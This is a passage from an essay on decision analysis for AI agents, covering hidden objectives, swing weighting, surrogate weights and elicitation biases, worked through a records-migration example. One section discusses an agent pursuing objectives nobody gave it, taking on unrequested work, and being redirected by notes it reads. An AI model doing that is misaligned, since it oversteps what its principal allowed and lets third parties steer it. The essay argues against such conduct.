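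All of this evidence is about people trying to recall what they want, so it applies most clearly to how an agent questions its principal. An agent that mentions how much people usually leave out will probably learn more than one that just asks whether there is anything else. If the agent puts the same prompts to itself, it risks adding objectives that don't matter to the principal, because a language model can produce nine more whenever it is asked for nine.

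### Sorting what the agent discovers

Once an agent has noticed a new concern, it has to work out where the concern belongs. Suppose the agent with the records has made six notes by the time it is halfway through:

| Note | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The move may cut off another team for 12 hours | Not yet clear |
| The other team will complain about being cut off | Duplicate of the outage |
| Copying should not overload the network | Means to a fast move |
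| The law requires the company to keep the records for seven years | Constraint, which all three options meet |
| The new system uses more electricity than the old one | No effect on the choice, because every option ends with the new system |
| The manual for the new system is out of date | A different decision |

Five of the six apparent conflicts disappear. The agent still has to obey the law, and it should tell someone about the manual, but it doesn't have to trade either of them against time or cost. A real list might not sort so neatly, because one item can matter for two reasons. For example, if overloading the network would also slow down everyone else in the building, the agent should count that effect under disruption to other people.

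The outage is harder to place. An earlier instruction may already have told the agent to keep the company's systems available, in which case the outage is a new fact about an existing objective. Or the company may have guaranteed the other team uninterrupted service, which makes avoiding the outage a constraint and rules out A and B.

Minimizing the outage may also be a means objective. Perhaps the company minds the outage only because it pays the other team while they can't work. The agent can then convert the outage into dollars and add it to the cost. At the original rate of about $62 for an hour of working time, A is still best if an hour of outage costs the company less than about $53, B is best between about $53 and $267, and C is best above that. The choice now depends on what an hour of outage costs, which the agent may be able to work out from the size of the team and its pay. If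 ten people are idle at $40 an hour, the outage costs $400 an hour and C is best.

Sorting the objectives doesn't remove the conflict if the company dislikes disrupting colleagues even when the disruption costs nothing, because avoiding the outage is then a new fundamental objective. The conflict also remains if the other team belongs to a customer, whose losses never appear in the company's accounts. In both cases, someone has to decide how much time and money the company should give up to prevent the outage. The outage can also matter for several reasons at once. If the company both pays idle staff and cares about goodwill, the agent should count the pay under cost and only the goodwill under disruption.

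### Who may add an objective

Someone has to decide whether the company does care about goodwill. In the experiments by Bond and colleagues, the researchers proposed objectives and the students decided which ones were theirs. The students ticked an average of 13.6 of the 28 objectives on the first master list and 14.8 of the 29 for internships, even though the lists came from researchers who had thought hard about the decision, with help from students who had faced it. It makes sense to let agents propose objectives, because people leave out about half of what matters to them. But about half of what a well-informed outsider suggests doesn't matter to them, so agents shouldn't adopt an objective just because it sounds sensible. Agents may guess better at work, where fewer objectives are a matter of taste and hardly anyone wants to cut off their colleagues.

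The case for letting agents infer objectives is strongest when the principal is unavailable. If the agent ignores the outage until someone approves avoiding it as an objective, it carries on with option A without considering the other team. Companies expect better of their employees. Keeney argues that when top managers state clearly what their organisation wants to achieve, they enable all employees to make decisions consistent with it. An agent could use the same statement to infer missing objectives.

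One objection to acting on an inferred objective is that it can cost the principal money. If the agent switches from A to B, it spares the other team ten hours of outage, but the move takes 15 hours longer. At $62 an hour, the company loses about $530, even after saving $400 on the move itself. The company might gladly pay that, but the agent would be guessing. A wrong guess about what the company values is also harder to catch than a wrong guess about the facts, because no one can check it by measurement. And if an agent adopts objectives from whatever it reads, anyone who can leave it a note can change what it pursues.

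A reasonable compromise would let the agent report any objective it finds. It could also use a new objective to choose among options that the principal has already allowed, as long as the cost is small and the agent tells the principal what it did. The company could say in advance whether $530 counts as small. But the agent shouldn't pursue an objective that nobody gave it by taking on new work, such as rewriting the other team's software so that it no longer needs the old system.

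The principal may not be able to settle the matter alone. If a manager tells the agent that the other team's outage doesn't matter, avoiding it is no longer one of the manager's objectives. But the other team still loses 12 hours, and the manager may have no authority over that team. Keeney advises collecting values separately from each affected party, such as fishermen who fear that offshore development will damage their fishery. The agent could likewise ask the other team how an outage would affect its work, and pass the answer to someone responsible for both teams.

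### Keeping the list short

A list of objectives can also be too long. Marttunen and colleagues report that this often happens in public decisions. Specialists want all of their indicators on the list, stakeholders add objectives that favor the option they prefer, and analysts don't like to refuse anyone. Agents are prone to the same problem because they can list concerns with almost no effort. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, found that an older model, GPT-4o Mini, usually produced 20 objectives for a decision, many of which were means to other objectives.

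A long list of objectives takes a lot of work to use. To compare three options on three objectives, an agent needs nine estimates and two trade-offs. With 20 objectives, it needs 60 estimates and 19 trade-offs, and the principal has to supply the trade-offs. If the agent stops work to collect them all, it may well get stuck. Minor concerns can also outweigh major ones when added together. Ten minor concerns weighted 0.03 each would count for as much as cost did in the company's original weights.

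Keeney and Raiffa proposed testing whether an objective belongs in the hierarchy by asking whether leaving it out could change the best option. Marttunen and colleagues think this question is too hard for most people to answer in their heads, but a computer can answer it easily. Using data from a plan for wastewater treatment in Switzerland, they started with equal weights, then varied the weight of one objective at a time between 0 and 0.25 and checked whether the ranking of the leading options changed. Varying the weight never changed the ranking for 12 of the objectives.

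An agent could run this test without asking the principal anything. The new system's electricity use fails the test immediately. The outage passes, because B overtakes A when the outage's weight rises above about 0.19. The agent must try every weight that the principal might plausibly choose, and with only three objectives, a plausible weight could be well above 0.25. Objectives that don't matter individually may still matter in combination.

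Another way to shorten a list is to rate each objective for its general importance and for how much the options differ on it. Clean groundwater is important, but the Swiss options all scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on one 0-to-1 measure of it, so it could have little effect on the choice.

Marttunen and colleagues used these ratings and the weight tests to remove six objectives, about a third of the total. The best option changed for only one of the ten stakeholders. However, they did this after the project had ended, relying on one expert's ratings, and many of the objectives favored the same options. In the records case, speed favors A while cost and the outage favor C, so dropping a single objective could easily change which option is best.

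An agent can keep a record of an objective without scoring it. Bond and colleagues describe a decision with 30 objectives, where 19 might help create options, eight might help screen out poor ones, and only five go into the formal comparison. Marttunen and colleagues add that it can be worth keeping an irrelevant objective visible to show stakeholders that someone considered it. The agent with the records could keep all six notes in its log, where its principal can read them, and ask for weights on only time, cost and the outage.

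## Setting weights by swings and revising them

The agent with the records now has to weight three objectives: time, cost and the outage. Asking the company how important each one is wouldn't tell the agent which option to choose, because the answers would leave out how much the options differ in time, cost and length of outage.

### Why importance depends on the range

No one can say how important cost is without knowing the amounts involved. A company that calls cost very important might spend an extra $5 to finish a day sooner but refuse to spend an extra $50,000. The agent needs to know how much the company values saving $800 compared with saving 30 hours.

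*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's Green Book on public spending, gives the example of buying a family car. If every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, however much the buyer cares about it.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what happens when weights ignore how much the options differ. An imaginary buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If we score each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, although they differ by only $200. The cheapest car wins with a weighted total of 7.0 out of 10, despite being the worst or joint worst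 on everything else.

The remedy is to multiply each weight by the new range divided by the range the buyer had in mind, then rescale the weights to add to 1. In Monat's example, this cuts the weight on price from 0.7 to about 0.18, and the most expensive car, which is best on everything except price, wins easily.

### Swing weighting step by step

Swing weighting avoids the problem by asking about the ranges from the start. A swing is a move from the worst to the best end of an attribute's impact range. For the two objectives that the company originally named, the method has five steps:

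1. Imagine every attribute at its worst. Here, that is a move that takes 40 hours and costs $1,000. None of the real options is this bad.
2. Choose the most valuable swing. The company may either cut the time to 10 hours or cut the cost to $200. Suppose it would rather cut the time. The time swing gets 100 points.
3. Rate the other swings against it. The company thinks saving $800 is worth half as much as saving 30 hours, so the cost swing gets 50 points.
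4. Normalise the ratings, which means dividing each by their total. Time gets 100/150, or 0.667, and cost gets 50/150, or 0.333.
5. Check the result with a direct trade-off.

The Government Analysis Function recommends having people rank the swings before they rate them, because people tend to repeat their rankings more reliably than their ratings.

The check in step 5 tests whether the company accepts the trade-offs its weights imply. If $800 is worth half as much as 30 hours, it is worth 15 hours, so the company should have no preference between a 40-hour move for $200 and a 25-hour move for $1,000. If the company says it would pay only $400 to save those 15 hours, then 30 hours are worth $800, and the cost swing should have 100 points instead of 50. The agent should point out the mismatch and ask the company which answer it stands by. The company may have meant both answers, if the first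 15 hours saved are worth less to it than the next 15. In that case, the straight-line values are wrong and the weights may be fine.

British civil servants set swing weights in a workshop, and the Green Book supplement recommends setting aside at least half a day for it in all but the simplest cases. An agent with one principal and two objectives can set them by asking two or three short questions.

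### Scoring the options before and after the discovery

With straight-line values over ranges of 10 to 40 hours, $200 to $1,000 and 0 to 12 hours of outage, the three options have these values:

| Option | Time | Cost | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the agent discovers the outage, only the first two columns count. A scores 0.667, B 0.500 and C 0.333. The company's answers imply that an hour is worth about $53, a little less than the $62 implied by the assumed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A is still the best option.

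After the discovery, the imagined worst case includes a 12-hour outage as well as 40 hours of work and a $1,000 bill. The agent needs to ask the company only one more question, which is how much removing the outage is worth compared with cutting the work to 10 hours. If the company says the two are worth the same, the ratings are 100 for time, 50 for cost and 100 for the outage, which give weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Option B, for example, then scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.633.

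| Option | Score before the discovery | Score after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.600 |

B is now the best option. Scores in the two columns can't be compared with each other, because a score of 0 now stands for a worse outcome than before. As the Government Analysis Function points out, only the differences between options count. Ratios are therefore not meaningful, and a score more than one and a half times A's doesn't make B one and a half times as good.

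We can convert those differences into money. At these weights, an hour of work is worth about $53 and an hour of outage about $133. B is about $933 better than A but only about $133 better than C. So choosing C by mistake would do little harm, but continuing with A would be a much more serious error.

The result is also more sensitive to some answers than to others. B wins if the outage swing is worth anything from 30 to 150 points, so a rough answer from the company is enough. But if the cost swing were worth more than 67 points instead of 50, C would win. The check on cost therefore matters now, although it made no difference to the choice between A and B when only time and cost counted and the company preferred the time swing. In a similar example with four criteria in the Green Book supplement, raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60% swaps the top two options.

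### Keeping the old ratio

The agent didn't have to ask about time and cost again. It kept their ratings, added one for the outage and normalised all three. If the new objective has weight w, each old weight becomes (1 − w) times what it was:

- Time: (1 − 0.4) × 0.667 = 0.4
- Cost: (1 − 0.4) × 0.333 = 0.2

Time still counts twice as much as cost, and the company will still pay about $53 to save an hour. Both weights have shrunk only because the weights have to add to 1.

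An objectives hierarchy makes this kind of revision easy because adding a branch doesn't change the weights inside the other branches. The Government Analysis Function's method is to weight the objectives within each branch first, and then to weight the branches by comparing the top-rated swing in each. The branch for the company's own resources contains time and cost, with weights of 0.667 and 0.333. The new branch, for disruption to other people, contains only the outage. The company rates the time swing and the outage swing equally, so the resources branch has 150 points in total and the disruption branch has 100, which gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying down the tree gives time a weight of 0.6 × 0.667, or 0.4, as before.

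The agent may keep the old ratio because learning about an outage doesn't, by itself, change what the company would pay for an hour. But the agent must check that nothing else about time or cost has changed.

### When the ranges change

Suppose the fast transfer service that option A relies on goes down, leaving only B and C. The ranges shrink to 15 hours, $400 and 2 hours of outage. The time and cost ranges are half what they were, so both ratings halve, to 50 and 25. The outage range is a sixth of what it was, so its rating falls to about 17. B still scores higher, with 0.545 to C's 0.455.

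An agent that rescaled the values to the new ranges but kept the old weights would get this wrong. B would score 0.4, for time, and C would score 0.6, for cost and outage. The agent would switch from B to C only because it had lost an option it wasn't going to choose anyway.

One way to avoid this is to set the ranges at the start and not change them. Monat recommends a global scale, which runs from the worst to the best level the decision maker can reasonably imagine, instead of the worst and best on offer. On a scale from $6,000 (scored 0) to $4,000 (scored 10), for example, televisions costing $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200 all score between 4 and 5. A scale from the most expensive television to the cheapest would spread their scores from 0 to 10.

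Monat proposes combining global scales with ordinary importance weights, arguing that people think in those terms and adjust their weights too little when ranges change. Using swing weights with a global scale corrects for the range only once if the person rates the swing across the whole scale, although Monat questions this combination because it seems to correct twice. An importance weight is correct only if the person had that same scale in mind, and asking about the swing is the simplest way to find out.

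### When an old objective stood in for the new one

The old ratio can also fail when the ranges stay the same. Suppose the company wanted a fast move partly because it assumed a shorter move would be less disruptive. Then some of the 100 points for time were really for avoiding disruption. Now that the outage has its own rating, those points count disruption a second time and in the wrong direction, because they favor the fastest option, which causes the longest outage.

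If 60 of the 100 points for time were actually for avoiding disruption, the rating for time should drop to 40. With cost at 50 and the outage at 100, the scores become 0.211 for A, 0.675 for B and 0.789 for C, so C wins. C overtakes B once the rating for time falls below about 83, so an agent that left it at 100 would choose the wrong option even if only 20 of those points were for avoiding disruption.

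The agent can test for this by asking, "If the move affected nobody else, would you still pay $800 to finish 15 hours sooner?" If the company says yes, the ratio of two to one stands. If it says it would pay only $300, its rating for time included a second objective, limiting the effect on other people, and the agent should rate time again.

The agent should also check for preferential independence, because without it no fixed ratio between time and cost is correct.

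### A parallel in the theory of probability

Economists and philosophers have studied a similar problem about beliefs. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person who rules out a possibility divides its probability among the rest in proportion to how likely each already was. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider someone who adds a possibility they had never thought of. When Columbus set out for India, for example, he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent as a possible result.

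Under their rule, the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two of the old possibilities E and F:

P(E) / P(F) = P⁺(E) / P⁺(F)

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the rule in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* with a trip to the cinema. You think tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realise it could also be a drama. This seems to give you no reason to change your mind about the language, so you should still think German is twice as likely as French.

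The rule for weights has the same form and depends on a similar assumption. Under one of Karni and Vierø's axioms, discovering new situations should not change which of two actions a person prefers if both have the same results in each of those situations. In the records case, the corresponding assumption is that learning about outages should not change which of two options is better if both cause the same outage.

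Neither rule determines how much weight the new objective should get. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event, but point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either. Similarly, the agent can work out how to reduce the weights on time and cost, but only the company can say that the outage deserves 100 points.

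Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship than it did before. You have done nothing irrational, but the ratio between two old possibilities has changed because the new possibility is evidence about them.

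A second version of the cinema example is closer to the problem of hidden objectives. You realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller rather than a comedy. You have divided the old kinds of film more finely without adding a new one. The company does something similar when it first separates "finish quickly" from "don't disrupt anyone".

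A defender of the rule could reply that these examples combine two changes. First you become aware of the surprise party and keep your old ratios, and then you learn something from it and revise them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing seems to prompt the second change. But two steps make sense as a procedure for an agent, which can keep the old ratio provisionally and then prompt the second step itself by asking whether the discovery gives the company a reason to change the ratio.

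*Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, reports experiments in which people did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when something unforeseen happened but parts of the old situation remained. The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds that people eventually abandon their old view of the world when a complete change of regime is possible. An agent might likewise keep the company's old ratio after finding one more affected team, but start again if it learned that the company was about to close the department that owns the records.

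The parallel with weights is only an analogy. Probabilities are about what is true, and further evidence can count against them, whereas the weights are about what the company wants. Shrinking a probability also makes a bet on that event worth less, but shrinking the weights on time and cost by the same factor doesn't change the price of an hour.

### When only the order is known

A busy manager may not want to give ratings at all, but may be willing to put the swings in order. Several formulas turn such an order into approximate weights, known as surrogate weights. The best known is the rank-order centroid. With N objectives, the one in position i gets the weight

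wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

For three objectives the weights are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. The first, for example, is a third of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

The sets of three weights that fit a given order form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The formula gives the triangle's centroid, which is the average of the corners. The centroid is a natural choice if every set of weights that fits the order is equally likely.

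In the records example, the result depends heavily on which objective comes first. If the order is time, outage, cost, A wins with 0.611, ahead of B at 0.593 and C at 0.389. If the order is outage, time, cost, C wins with 0.722, ahead of B at 0.704 and A at 0.278. The first order therefore leads to a 12-hour outage and the second to none. A company that rated time and the outage equally, at 100 points each, could give either order if the agent insisted on one. Its ratings favor B, but B doesn't win under either order. The agent should therefore allow ties. If time and the outage share the top two weights equally, at 0.444 each, B wins with 0.648.

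The formula also breaks the rule about keeping old ratios. When time and cost are the only objectives, it gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of three to one, which values an hour at $80. If the agent then ranks the outage between them, the ratio rises to 5.5 to one and the value of an hour to about $147, even though nothing has happened to make the company value its time more. An agent that already has swing ratings for the old objectives should therefore keep them, even if it can only get a rank for the new one.

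Other formulas give less weight to the top objective. Rank sum gives three objectives 3, 2 and 1 points, and rank reciprocal gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a point. SR, short for sum reciprocal, combines the two. Each then divides the points by their total. For the records, they lead to these choices:

| Formula | Weights in order | Time, outage, cost | Outage, time, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | A | C |
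| Rank reciprocal | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | B | C |
| SR | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | B | C |
| Rank sum | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | B | B and C tie |

If the company puts time first, the formula the agent's developer happened to pick determines whether the other team loses 12 hours or 2.

### How well surrogate weights work

Researchers usually compare these formulas by simulation. A program generates "true" weights and a set of options, gives the formula only the order of the weights, and checks whether the formula picks the best option under the true weights. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016) simulated two million such decisions in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*. With three objectives and three options, the centroid picked the best option in 90.2% of cases when the program drew the true weights evenly from all sets that add to 1, and in 87.3% when it drew each weight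 separately and then rescaled them all. SR picked the best option in 89.3% and 89.1% of cases, respectively.

The difference is bigger in larger problems. With 12 objectives and 12 options, the centroid's success rate is 83.4% with the first kind of weights and 73.4% with the second, while SR's is 80.2% and 81.7%. The centroid does well in the first test partly because its weights are exactly the average of those the computer draws. The best formula therefore depends on how real people's weights are spread, which nobody knows.

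Asking people for slightly more than an order helps more than changing the formula. Danielson and Ekenberg also tested methods in which people say whether an objective is as important as the next one, or slightly, clearly or much more important. CSR, a version of SR that uses these answers, found the best option in 93.8% and 92.5% of the cases with three objectives and three options. If the company says that the time and outage swings are equally important and both slightly more important than the cost swing, CSR gives weights of exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same as the swing ratings. If the company says "clearly more important" instead, the weights change a little and B still wins.

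*Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) finds no agreement on the best formula for turning a ranking alone into weights. When people also say how strong their preferences are, Danielson recommends CSR. Danielson helped develop that method, but the survey also cites a 2024 review by Chergui and Jiménez-Martín that reached the same conclusion.

These success rates assume that the order of objectives is right. *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?* (Shkurina, 2026) simulated 4.8 million decisions among ten options, in which an expert sometimes swapped neighbouring objectives by mistake. It tested RANCOM, a method that calculates weights from an order alone. When options were scored with an additive model and mistakes were rare, RANCOM found the best option about 75% of the time. When mistakes were common and there were three objectives, it succeeded 63.9%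 of the time. A statistical correction raised that figure to 82.6%, but it relied on feedback that was always right about whether each weight was too high or too low. An agent whose principal could give such feedback could ask for the weights instead.

The simulations may also overstate how well the formulas would work in a case like the records. In both studies, the computer chose each option's values at random, so some options were good at nearly everything and would win under almost any weights. The agent's options are harder to separate, because the fast one is also expensive and disruptive.

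An agent that can't ask anyone could calculate weights from the options themselves. Some methods give more weight to attributes on which the options differ more. One of them, CRITIC, also gives more weight to attributes that don't duplicate others. Danielson suggests using such weights only as a starting point or a supplementary analysis, because they measure information, not value. The agent could learn from them that the three options differ a lot in the outage they cause, but not how much the company cares about that.

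A ranking without numbers can be enough if the agent combines it with ratings it already has. Suppose the company has rated time at 100 and cost at 50, and says only that avoiding the outage is worth less than saving the 30 hours but more than saving the $800. Avoiding the outage must then be worth between 50 and 100 points, and B is the best option throughout that range.

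## How weighting fails in human use

Option B is best in the records case because the company rated removing the outage at 100 points and saving $800 at 50. Decades of experiments have found that ratings like these depend partly on things that should make no difference, such as the number the questioner starts from or how many lines an objective takes up on a list. An agent that asks people for weights also gets these errors, and two of these errors are most likely just after the agent has discovered something.

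### Weights that ignore the range

When an attribute's range changes, people tend to leave its weight roughly where it was, a bias known as range insensitivity. Keeney called it "the most common critical mistake". *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports an experiment that varied the ranges. On an index where 1 means the full adjustment the theory requires, people averaged 0.34.

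The way people are asked for weights makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that people who rated importance directly ignored the range of an attribute's values, while swing weights and trade-off questions reflected it better. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found swing and trade-off weights more sensitive to the range than direct ratings.

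In defence of direct ratings, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* that people who rate importance already have a plausible range in mind, and sensibly keep their weights the same when someone adds or removes an odd option. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the others.

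Suppose the agent with the records finds a fourth way to finish. Option D takes 10 hours, costs $1,000 and cuts the other team off for 48 hours. Nobody would choose it, because A takes the same time, costs the same and causes a quarter of the outage. But D widens the outage range from 12 hours to 48, so the outage values become 0.75 for A, 0.958 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D.

| Option | Outage weight left at 0.4 | Outage swing rescaled to 400 points |
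|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.727 |
| B | 0.683 | 0.833 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.818 |
| D | 0.400 | 0.182 |

If the outage weight stays at 0.4, A wins, and the other team loses 12 hours because of an option that was never a serious candidate. The company's implicit price for an hour of outage has fallen from about $133 to about $33, although nobody has changed their mind about it. If the swing is rescaled to 400 points, B wins, as before.

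A much smaller correction would have been enough, because B overtakes A once the rating passes 120. A person who made only a third of the required adjustment would still get the right answer. The bigger danger is that the agent reuses a weight it collected before D appeared, so nobody makes any adjustment.

The agent could delete dominated options before it sets the ranges, but that wouldn't help if D took nine hours instead of ten, because A would no longer dominate it. It is safer to keep the original 12-hour scale and let D score below zero, or to rescale the rating. Marttunen and colleagues report that when people give the weights themselves, showing them the ranges and teaching them about the problem both reduce the bias.

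### Splitting one objective into two

People usually give an objective more total weight when it is split into parts. Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on this splitting bias, including one by Weber and colleagues in 1988 and one by Hämäläinen and Alaja in 2008, and all five detected it. The bias persisted even when researchers told people to avoid it, although some of Hämäläinen and Alaja's students treated the task as an exercise in minimizing the bias.

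An agent could easily cause this by reporting its findings in more detail. Suppose it learns that the outage affects two teams, and asks the company to rate each team's outage separately. The company gives each 100 points. C now scores 0.714, B 0.690 and A 0.286, so C wins. If the company meant its original 100 points to cover everyone affected, it should split them between the two outages, and B should still win with 0.633.

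The extra points could also be justified. If the company thought the outage affected only one team when it gave it 100 points, it may want to give 200 once it learns of the second. The agent can find out by asking the company how much sparing both teams is worth in total, compared with saving 30 hours of work.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, objected that earlier experiments had drawn conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. A further experiment confirmed that individuals' weights do change with the structure of the list. Pöyhönen attributed this to people often using numbers only to rank objectives. Someone who gives 100, 90, 80 and 70 points down a list will give an objective far more in total when it is split across two lines. In another of Pöyhönen's experiments, this bias shrank when people knew more about the method.

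### Five methods and one set of preferences

If the numbers people give express little more than an order of importance, different weighting methods should produce different weights from the same person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) tested this in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* with 407 people, most of them students. Each person thought of three jobs or careers that were realistic for them, chose two to five attributes for comparing the options, and weighted those attributes by five methods in random order.

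Two of these were swing weighting and direct rating. In the third, SMART, people give the least important attribute 10 points and rate the others above it. In the fourth, they make trade-offs between pairs of attributes. The fifth was the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two attributes at a time in words such as "strongly more important", and a table converts the words into ratios from 1 to 9.

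In theory, all five methods measure the same weights, but only 69% of the participants got the same top-ranked job from all five, and 56% got the same complete ranking.

Under the analytic hierarchy process with its usual scale, people's most important attribute came out almost four times as important as the next one, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 times under the other methods. Some participants used a different scale, in which "very strongly more important" meant a ratio of 4 instead of 7. They chose each phrase about as often as everyone else, so they probably paid attention to the words and not the ratios.

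The other methods had a similar problem. In swing weighting, 62% of people used only multiples of ten. A person might rate two attributes 100 and 80, then give a third 50. The largest weight is now twice the smallest instead of 1.25 times, mainly because the person moved down to another round number.

Trade-off questions avoid round scores, but people found them difficult. Of 373 people, 35 gave an answer implying that one of their own attributes was worth nothing. One such answer is that a job with the best salary and the worst career prospects is no better than a job with the worst of both.

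Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also calculated rank-order centroid weights, which use only the order of the attributes. For 76% to 78% of people, these weights gave the same top job as each of the four methods other than the analytic hierarchy process. Those four methods agreed with one another for 80% to 86% of people. Using people's numerical judgments rather than just their rankings therefore increased agreement only slightly.

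Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs, in order to reveal inconsistencies. This is sensible for choosing a career, but a company that has delegated a records move is unlikely to answer five rounds of questions about it.

### Starting numbers and wording

SMART starts at 10 and swing weighting starts at 100, and people tend to stay close to the number they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) asked 146 university students in Tehran to weight four attributes of public transport: cost, time, comfort and effect on the environment. About 55% of the students gave scores below 50 when using SMART, compared with about 17% when using swing weighting.

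The average weights below are for the 108 students who named the same most and least important attributes under both methods.

| Attribute in order of weight | SMART | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.420 | 0.362 |
| Second | 0.306 | 0.283 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| Least important | 0.068 | 0.128 |

Swing weighting gave the least important attribute almost twice as much weight as SMART did. A difference like that could change what happens to the records. Working upward from 10 points for cost, the company might give time and the outage 20 each, which makes B the best option. Working downward from 100 for time and the outage, it might give cost 70, which makes C narrowly the best.

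Rezaei and colleagues propose the best-worst method as a remedy. A person compares the most important attribute with all the others, then compares all the others with the least important one, scoring each comparison from 1 to 9. A program then finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. The researchers hope the effects of the two opposite starting points cancel out.

The best-worst method gave the most important attribute a weight of 0.555, well above the weights from SMART and swing weighting. Rezaei and colleagues take the wider spread of weights as a sign of less bias. They rely partly on an earlier experiment by Rezaei, in which people estimated quantities with known answers. Both SMART and swing weighting made those estimates too similar. But nobody knows the students' true weights for transport, and the method's 1-to-9 scale may spread weights out by itself, as it did in the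 analytic hierarchy process. Rezaei invented the method, so an independent test would be useful.

Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, found that anchoring also affects the value scores that the weights multiply. In one experiment, 320 people were asked to name the rent that lay halfway in value between the cheapest and the most expensive, and then to do the same for commuting distance. The questioner opened with a low figure for some people and a high one for others. The opening figure moved the average answer by 7% of the range for rent and 5% for distance, and the same option received an average overall value of 0.52 in one group and 0.59 in the other. Asking without an opening figure, or asking from both ends, gave results in between.

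Sun found a less obvious anchor in trade-off questions, which is the attribute the analyst builds them all around. With three attributes, the middle one had an average weight of 0.272 when the questions were built around the most important attribute and 0.331 when they were built around the least important. For one person, the difference was 0.66. When Sun ranked simulated groups of five options with each set of weights, the two rankings matched on the order of only about 85% of pairs. A version that combines both kinds of question gave rankings closer to each of these two than the two were to each other.

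The weights people give also depend on how the question is worded. An agent could ask the company what it would pay to finish 15 hours sooner, or how much it would have to save to accept finishing 15 hours later. Sun found that people gave their most important attribute more weight when the trade-off was worded as a gain than as a loss. Asking both ways and averaging the answers reduced the effect, as did describing every attribute in the same terms or combining several people's judgments.

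### Measures that stand in for something else

People also give too much weight to proxy measures, which track what matters only indirectly. Marttunen and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment on pollution control by Fischer and colleagues. Participants gave more weight to the level of emissions than their concern about the resulting illness justified. To weight emissions properly, they would have needed to know how much illness a given amount causes, and most people don't know that.

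Hours of outage are a proxy too. Twelve hours overnight might not affect the other team at all, while two hours before a deadline might ruin a week's work. Marttunen and colleagues mention a proposal to have experts judge how the technical measures relate to the things people care about, and to ask everyone else only about those things. In the records example, the other team could estimate how much work would be lost, and the company would only have to say how much it would give up to prevent that loss.

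### Weights in 61 real applications

In most of these experiments, students made decisions that had no consequences. Marttunen and colleagues therefore looked for the same biases in 61 published applications of MCDA to environmental and energy problems in 25 countries. Together these applications contained 230 sets of weights. The number of objectives at the bottom of the hierarchy ranged from 3 to 51 and averaged 14.6.

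In most of the applications, people weighted the broad branches of the hierarchy separately from the objectives inside them. This can cause what Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias. Suppose seven objectives matter equally, with two in one branch and five in the other. The larger branch should have two and a half times the weight of the smaller one. But a person comparing headings such as "economy" and "environment" may not think about how many objectives each contains. If they give the headings similar weights, each objective in the larger branch gets too little weight.

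The researchers could check for this in 103 sets of weights from 23 applications with uneven branches. In 71% of the sets, objectives in the smallest branch had more weight on average than those in the largest. In 20 sets, the top objective wasn't in the branch with the most weight, and in 17 of those it was in the smallest branch.

The hierarchy for the records is uneven in the same way, with time and cost in one branch and only the outage in the other. If the company gave the two branches equal weight instead of comparing the swings inside them, the outage's weight would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and B and C would tie at 0.667.

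Uneven weights don't prove bias. An analyst may give an objective its own branch because everyone thinks it is important, in which case it deserves a high weight. Marttunen and colleagues couldn't test this because the participants' true weights were unknown.

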